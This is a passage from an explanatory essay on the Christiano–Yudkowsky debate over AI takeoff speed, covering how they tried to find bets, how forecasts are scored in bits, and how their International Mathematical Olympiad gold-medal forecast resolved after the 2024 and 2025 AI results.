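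Bets were also hard to find because Yudkowsky spread his probability over many possible futures, while Christiano concentrated his on the boring ones. On Codex, for example, Yudkowsky offered to bet on "literally anything else" against the steady growth that Christiano expected. Christiano wanted to bet on whether its value would be above or below some figure, because a failed product would surprise him no more than it would surprise Yudkowsky. They disagreed only about big jumps in value, and Yudkowsky considered any particular jump unlikely too. He later said it would be "hella difficult" to find an event to which he gave 75% and Christiano gave 25%.

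They also cared about different things. Yudkowsky wanted to know what new things AI would be able to do, and said he cared much less than Christiano about how much money people invested in Intel. Christiano usually asked what an ability was worth. He expected Yudkowsky to point to a new application that nobody had been measuring, and expected to reply that it wasn't very valuable. Without a shared measure of progress, they could disagree about whether the same event was a jump.

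### Eight bets at 4% and 12%

Christiano's solution was to combine many small disagreements. He and Yudkowsky measured the result in bits of epistemic credit, the weight a forecaster gains over a rival by giving a higher probability to an event that then happens. One bit doubles the forecaster's relative weight.

Suppose there are eight possible events, and Christiano gives each a 4% chance while Yudkowsky gives each 12%. An event that happens multiplies Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's by 0.12/0.04 = 3. An event that doesn't happen multiplies Christiano's relative weight by 0.96/0.88, or about 1.09. If none of the eight happens, Christiano gains a factor of

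(0.96/0.88)⁸ ≈ 2.0.

If exactly one happens, Yudkowsky gains a factor of

3 × (0.88/0.96)⁷ ≈ 1.6.

Christiano gave the second figure as about 1.5. The table adds how likely each result is if the eight events are independent.

| Events that happen | Probability if 4% is right | Probability if 12% is right | Who gains, and by what factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 36% | Christiano, 2.0 |
| 1 | 24% | 39% | Yudkowsky, 1.6 |
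| 2 | 3.5% | 19% | Yudkowsky, 5.3 |
| 3 or more | 0.3% | 6% | Yudkowsky, 17 or more |

Even if Yudkowsky's figure is exactly right, Christiano comes out ahead more than a third of the time. If Christiano's figure is right, he gains an average of one bit of evidence for every 17 or 18 bets. To become a hundred times as credible as Yudkowsky, he would need 53 bets in a row to go his way. They would probably need more than that, because events in AI are rarely independent and one breakthrough could decide several bets at once.

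After months of discussion, Christiano and Yudkowsky had both given public probabilities on only one question of this kind, about the International Mathematical Olympiad. One question was too few, because when both forecasters consider an event unlikely and it doesn't happen, the result provides very little evidence about which of them understands the world better.

### The quarrel over who owed predictions

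Christiano thought Yudkowsky was obliged to name a bet. If past events had favored Yudkowsky's view, it must have made them more likely than Christiano's did, and the two views should also differ about some future events. If they didn't, Christiano was content to say that he and Yudkowsky agreed about everything before AGI. But then Yudkowsky couldn't claim that AlphaGo or GPT-3 had proved him right, or say in five years that the world had looked as he expected.

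Yudkowsky replied that Christiano didn't need an opponent. If he believed the future was more predictable than Yudkowsky did, he could write down his view of the next five years and take credit when it came true. Demis Hassabis had done this by predicting that he could master Go, and Amodei by predicting that bigger language models would keep improving. Yudkowsky said he would disagree wherever he could. He also complained that it wasn't enough for Christiano to say afterwards that GPT-3 hadn't surprised him.

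Christiano asked what he would learn from publishing predictions alone. He had a list of past bets and forecasts, but if 2 out of 20 unlikely things happened, he wouldn't know whether to listen more to Yudkowsky unless he knew what Yudkowsky had expected. He also said his own predictions all felt boring to him, so he didn't see why he should be the one to produce bold ones.

Christiano and Yudkowsky each had a point, but about different questions. Christiano could build a forecasting record alone, and he partly did by giving figures for translation, Codex and growth. That record could show that he was a good forecaster, but it couldn't support or refute Yudkowsky's claim that events had surprised people like Christiano more than people like Yudkowsky, because that claim compares two sets of expectations. Since Yudkowsky made the claim, he should have been ready to supply his own expectations.

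One of Yudkowsky's defenders later argued that he had never claimed to foresee the path AI development would take. The defender said the outcome is easier to predict than the path, just as physicists could know that people would be able to reach the Moon without knowing when they would go. This position is consistent, and it explains why Yudkowsky found so little to bet on. But AlphaGo and GPT-3 were part of the path, so someone who claims to know only the outcome can't count them as successes, though he can still use them to criticize people who said such things wouldn't happen.

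Christiano eventually apologized for sounding frustrated, said it had been particularly bad of him to claim the epistemic high ground, and explained that he had found Yudkowsky's commentary condescending. He wasn't sure betting was a good use of their time and thought it might be better to agree to disagree. Yudkowsky said he lacked the stamina to write out his own account of how the next five years might go.

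### What they have said since

In the MIRI-hosted discussion thread that closed the series in 2022, Christiano said he usually answers questions with probability distributions. He felt that he could answer far more questions from his picture of the world than Yudkowsky could from his, "rather than bailing with 'the future is hard to predict'". He suspected that Yudkowsky was overselling his own way of thinking about the future, but thought their different communication styles mattered more.

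Yudkowsky often complained that people who were hopeful about alignment couldn't describe in detail how things would go well. Ngo thought the positions were reversed when Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to forecast the next decade of machine learning. Matthew "Vaniver" Gray, another participant, agreed that Christiano seemed willing to be specific and Yudkowsky didn't, but thought the two cases were different because Yudkowsky often seemed to be saying only that he had no special knowledge of the near future.

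That June, Christiano published a longer assessment, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that most people greatly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognizable. He thought this transition would more likely take years than decades, with a real chance of months. But he still considered it mostly unjustified to expect AI to improve itself extremely fast before it could make superhuman contributions to other fields.

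Yudkowsky conceded on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2023 that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought the technology would scale to. In September 2021 he had told Christiano that AGI would need at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four, beyond larger versions of existing models. His surprise at GPT-4 is some evidence for Christiano's emphasis on scale, but weaker evidence about takeoff, because a method can go further than expected and still lead to a sudden jump later.

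Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, again treats the outcome as easy to predict and the path and timing as hard. Christiano joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024 and has said little in public about takeoff since. Neither man seems to have gone back and scored the candidate bets from 2021.

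## The Mathematical Olympiad prediction and its outcome

Both men gave numbers on one question, whether an AI would soon win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Contestants have four and a half hours to work on three problems on each of two days. Each problem is worth seven points, and about a tenth of contestants win gold. Researchers had already proposed an "IMO Grand Challenge" to build an AI that could win gold under similar conditions.

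### From 1% to 8%

In November 2021 Yudkowsky said he "would not be surprised at all" if AI made shocking progress on theorem proving in 2023 and then met the Grand Challenge in 2024. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by 2024 at about 1%. His first impression was that even 2025 was too early, and he estimated the chance by the end of that year at under 4%.

Forecasters on Metaculus estimated about an 8% chance that the challenge would be met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. When Yudkowsky heard this, he doubled the probability to "at least 16%". He hadn't studied the question and said he would need to look into it before deciding how much higher to go.

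Christiano then went through the ten contests from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very impressive theorem prover would do on each. He thought gold was unlikely in four of the years, tough but possible in another four, and easier to imagine in 2011 and 2015. He had been at the IMO in 2008, but he had underestimated how often four complete solutions are enough for gold. He also realized that developers could try again every year until they got an easy set of problems. He raised his figure from 4% to 8% and said he deserved to lose some points for the earlier estimate.

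Christiano gave a fuller explanation in 2025 on the page of a Manifold prediction market about the forecast, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. People bet mainly with play money on Manifold. He thought he had made the classic mistake of overestimating how hard tasks in his own field are for a machine. Yudkowsky had also picked the topic on which he disagreed most with Christiano, which made it more likely that the topic would be one Christiano was wrong about. Christiano suspected that he had kept his final figure too low because he wanted to be consistent with his first answer.

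His main concern had been that a traditional theorem prover would do well on problems that suit machines, such as geometry and certain kinds of equations. He estimated that this would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. If such a prover had existed for all four contests from 2022 to 2025, and the years were independent, the chance of at least one suitable year would have been 34–59%. His 8% therefore implies that he mostly doubted anyone would build the prover in time.

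### What would count as gold

Christiano set out both forecasts in a February 2022 post called *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They concerned whether, at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that contest would win gold. Christiano put the probability below 8% and gave Yudkowsky's as above 16%.

But Yudkowsky had described a slightly different event. The Grand Challenge required developers to make their AI open-source before the contest, and he didn't want a "foolish little real-world obstacle" like that to decide the question. He therefore predicted that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025, and suggested testing it on past IMO problems that the AI hadn't seen in training. Christiano didn't care about open-source either, but he wanted the AI to exist before the contest, because it is hard to be sure that a newer model hasn't seen the problems and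 their solutions.

If a company had announced in November 2025 that its new model could solve that July's problems, Yudkowsky could have claimed success even though the event Christiano was forecasting had not happened. Christiano said he would probably have given 10% instead of 8% if attempts on the 2025 problems had counted until the end of the year. He would have gone much higher if an AI could attempt any past contest at any time. He invited Yudkowsky to say how he would judge the result.

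Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted the conditions under which he would concede:

- The AI has to solve enough problems completely to reach the gold threshold, with no partial credit.
- It can write proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check, but it must settle on one proof for each problem.
- It has four and a half hours for each day's problems.
- Its developers must choose the software and the computers before they see the problems. They can't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one.
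- A company can grade its own proofs if its conclusion looks defensible.

These terms are lenient about grading but strict about timing. Most of them concern ways a company could get a gold-level score without having a system ready on the day.

### Scoring the forecasts

No money was at stake, only epistemic credit. Christiano emailed Yudkowsky and then treated his "at least 16%" as exactly 16%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

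log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.

If no AI did, Christiano would gain

log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits,

or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who trusted the two men equally would give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight after a gold medal, and Christiano 52% if there was none.

Each man's own probability gave him an expected gain of only 0.04 or 0.05 bits, so neither had much reason to think the forecast would vindicate him. Christiano wanted to give Yudkowsky the chance to name a higher probability, because he thought Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit for a gold medal. A higher probability would also have given Christiano more credit if there was no medal.

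One commenter thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight would be "far too strong", since neither man had put much effort into the question, and would have multiplied the winner's weight by something like 1.05 if Yudkowsky won and 1.005 if Christiano did. Christiano replied that his figures were the natural ones for combining two forecasters, but he largely accepted the criticism, because the forecast compared what each man thought after a few hours at most, while people wanted to know whose model of AI was right. He moved the claim about doubling to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

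The commenter was right about how the bit can be used. It is a fair score for this one question, but a reader who gives Yudkowsky twice as much weight on takeoff because of it assumes that his quick guess about a mathematics contest came from the same reasoning as his views on takeoff.

Christiano was also uneasy about holding the more unusual position. Another commenter believed that most people in deep learning would give a probability even higher than 16%. Christiano thought that academics in AI would probably side with him, but he would have preferred a question on which his own probability was closer to 50% and Yudkowsky held the contrarian view.

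### One point short in 2024

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how two systems solved four of that year's six problems. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. It combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee, gave the proofs 28 points, one short of the 29 needed for gold.

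The systems would have failed to meet Christiano's conditions even with a higher score. They took up to three days on some problems, and people first had to translate the problems into formal language. Some readers suspected that the translation had given away an answer, because the formal version of problem 6 contained the number that contestants had to find. Gowers explained that nobody had given AlphaProof the number. It had generated several hundred guesses, ruled out many with simple counterexamples, and then worked on a short list.

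Christiano had said in 2022 that a silver medal wouldn't change his views. He gave a bronze or silver perhaps a 20% chance, much higher than a gold, and he and Yudkowsky had made no forecasts about those medals. But the result did make gold look achievable a year before the deadline. Manifold traders put the chance of gold at 82% at one point in 2025, though it had fallen to 45% shortly before the contest.

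### Two gold-level scores in 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores within a week of the July 2025 contest. Their models solved the same five of the six problems, and each earned 35 of the 42 points, exactly the gold threshold. Neither model earned any points on the sixth problem, so one incomplete proof among the other five would have put it below gold.

OpenAI announced its result first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the company tested an unreleased language model in two 4.5-hour sessions, without the internet or other tools. Three former IMO medalists graded the proofs. OpenAI said it had built the model for general reasoning and had not trained it specifically for the IMO.

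Google DeepMind waited for the IMO's own coordinators to grade its proofs by the criteria they used for students. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model read the problems in ordinary language, without anyone translating them, and finished within the time limit. It had more specific preparation than OpenAI described for its own model. DeepMind trained it further on theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and included general tips on IMO problems in its instructions.

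The coordinators confirmed that DeepMind's solutions were complete and correct, but they didn't check the system that had produced them. The Sun Malaysia's *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold-level scores* reports that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organizers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used. Outsiders therefore have to take the companies' word on several of Christiano's conditions, including the time limit and the ban on reporting only the best of many attempts. The conclusion doesn't depend on OpenAI's graders alone, because two companies reported the same score and one had its proofs officially graded.

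Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, published *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* in 2025. It compares the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team.

| Problem | Field | Difficulty rating | Solved by both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
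| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

The problems were unusually favorable to a system that was reliable on easy and medium questions. An IMO normally has two hard problems, but the 2025 contest had one. It was one of only two contests since 2000 with at least five problems whose difficulty was rated 25 or lower. Christiano had worried in 2021 that developers who tried every year would eventually get a convenient set of problems.

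The result is still valid despite the luck, because Christiano's 8% had allowed for easy years. But the medal is weaker evidence about the models' best work than the word "gold" suggests. Five human contestants got full marks, while neither model found even the right answer to problem 6.

### The hardest problem

For this reason, Christiano had made a separate forecast, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests. To avoid arguing afterwards about which problem was hardest, he chose problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Combinatorics deals with counting and arranging things, and its problems often need an idea devised for that one problem, which he thought would be very hard for machines.

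Commenters immediately found weaknesses in the rule. The committee chooses problems that are hard for people, and some of those are easy for a computer. Problem 3 in 2005, for example, was an inequality that a suitable program might prove in one line. Christiano agreed there might be a 10% chance that such an inequality would be the hardest problem at one of the four contests, and a 50% chance that an AI would then solve it if somebody made a serious effort. Those figures multiply to 5%, already above his 4%. He called this a general error in his forecasting rather than a claim about AI.

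In 2024, AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants solved. But Christiano's rule selected problem 3 that year, because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and DeepMind's systems failed to solve problem 3. Without the rule's exceptions, problem 6 would have been selected, and only the time limit would have kept AlphaProof's solution from counting against his forecast.

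The rule is easier to apply to 2025. Problem 6 was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory, so neither exception applies and problem 6 was the hardest. Neither model solved it, so Christiano's forecast held. He gets no credit against Yudkowsky because Yudkowsky never gave a probability. If Yudkowsky had said 12%, for instance, Christiano would have gained another eighth of a bit.

The commenters had disagreed about whether an AI was more likely to win gold or to solve the "hardest" problem, as Christiano defined it. One thought solving the hardest problem was more likely and offered to bet on it. A former jury member of another mathematics contest argued that gold was much easier. He pointed to 2015, when he thought specialized software could have scored 35 points without coming close to solving the combinatorics problem at the end. The 2025 result looked much like his example, except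 that the systems that won gold were language models rather than specialized software.

### Who won

Christiano has conceded the gold medal forecast. The market's rules required only one of the two men to acknowledge an AI's success, and a commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that the market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have given a formal verdict, but despite the mismatch in terms, the July results satisfy his version too, since a model that can win gold in July still has the technical capability in December. The 2026 contest can't change the outcome because the forecast covered contests only up to 2025.

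Yudkowsky gains his bit, but he gave the event 16%, which means he expected it not to happen, and other people did better. A forecaster's surprise at an event is log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability they gave it, so lower is better. The table includes two other forecasts that commenters mentioned under Christiano's post.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits |
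| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 bits |
| A commenter who gave an estimate | 30% | 1.7 bits |
| The Manifold market, after an early trade | 40% | 1.3 bits |

The market moved oddly at first, and the person who bet it down from 58% to 40% thought the probability was still too high. The market shouldn't carry much weight as an expert forecast, but its estimate was closer to the outcome than Christiano's or Yudkowsky's. The commenter who had suggested 30% relied on little more than an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought.

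Some people in the field were further off. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, as saying that in 2021 he predicted AI would score only 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a much easier set of competition problems, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

### Early and abrupt are different things

In his 2022 post, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard (fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would also take it as some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict.

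Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, and going from 30% to 50% multiplies them by 2.3, so he thought a gold medal would be slightly stronger evidence about the speed of takeoff than about its date. Combined with his overall 8% probability of a gold medal, the second change implies that he gave it about a 13% chance if takeoff was going to be fast and about 6% if it wasn't.

But he said his update would be "somewhat more limited", though in the same direction, if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. This qualification applies to what happened, but he didn't give figures for it. If the evidence were half as strong, measured in bits, his probabilities would rise to about 32% for transformative AI by 2040 and 40% for a hard takeoff.

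A gold medal by July 2025 is fairly good evidence that AI's mathematical ability rose faster than Christiano expected. He said just before the contest that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations, which was still within the range he had allowed for. Mathematics is also only one field, and it suits machine learning better than most because people or software can check whether a proof is right.

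Steady progress can produce a result earlier than expected if it is faster than people thought. The gold medal isn't evidence of abruptness, because it wasn't far above what previous systems could do. DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points a year earlier, and AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 for difficulty, harder than anything the 2025 models solved. Epoch AI argues that the main advance was in reliability, since each model had to submit a single proof for each problem and got five out of five right.

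Progress looks more sudden if one considers only language models that write ordinary proofs. In March 2025, no such model did well at first on the American olympiad, which is about as difficult as the IMO. By May, a version of Gemini Deep Think had solved a problem from that contest rated 30, and by July two models had reached the gold threshold at the IMO. That is very fast, although Epoch AI had thought in the spring that existing models already had much of the necessary ability. The new models also needed no hand translation and took hours instead of days, improvements that the rise from 28 to 35 points doesn't reflect.

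Christiano linked the medal to a fast takeoff because he thought it would show that progress depends on whether people make a serious engineering effort, rather than on gradual increases in model size. If so, an ability could appear quickly once somebody decided to work on it. OpenAI's project gives this idea some support. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a team of three started the project only a few months before the contest.

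However, those three people were building on a reasoning model that OpenAI had developed at great expense, using methods that its competitors were also working on. DeepMind got the same score at the same contest, and so did Harmonic, a smaller company whose model writes formal proofs. Since three developers solved the same five problems at almost the same time, it is hard to argue that one had found something the others had missed. This looks much more like the close competition Christiano described than like a decisive idea from a neglected area of research.

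Counting this as a success for his view of competition would be unfair, though, because he had said in advance that the forecast wouldn't test it. Investment in theorem proving had been low in 2022, so his theory about crowded fields barely applied. There was also almost no trend to extrapolate, and he thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods. He called the forecast mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field in which he had never worked. That intuition was wrong about gold medals but held up through 2025 on the hardest problems.
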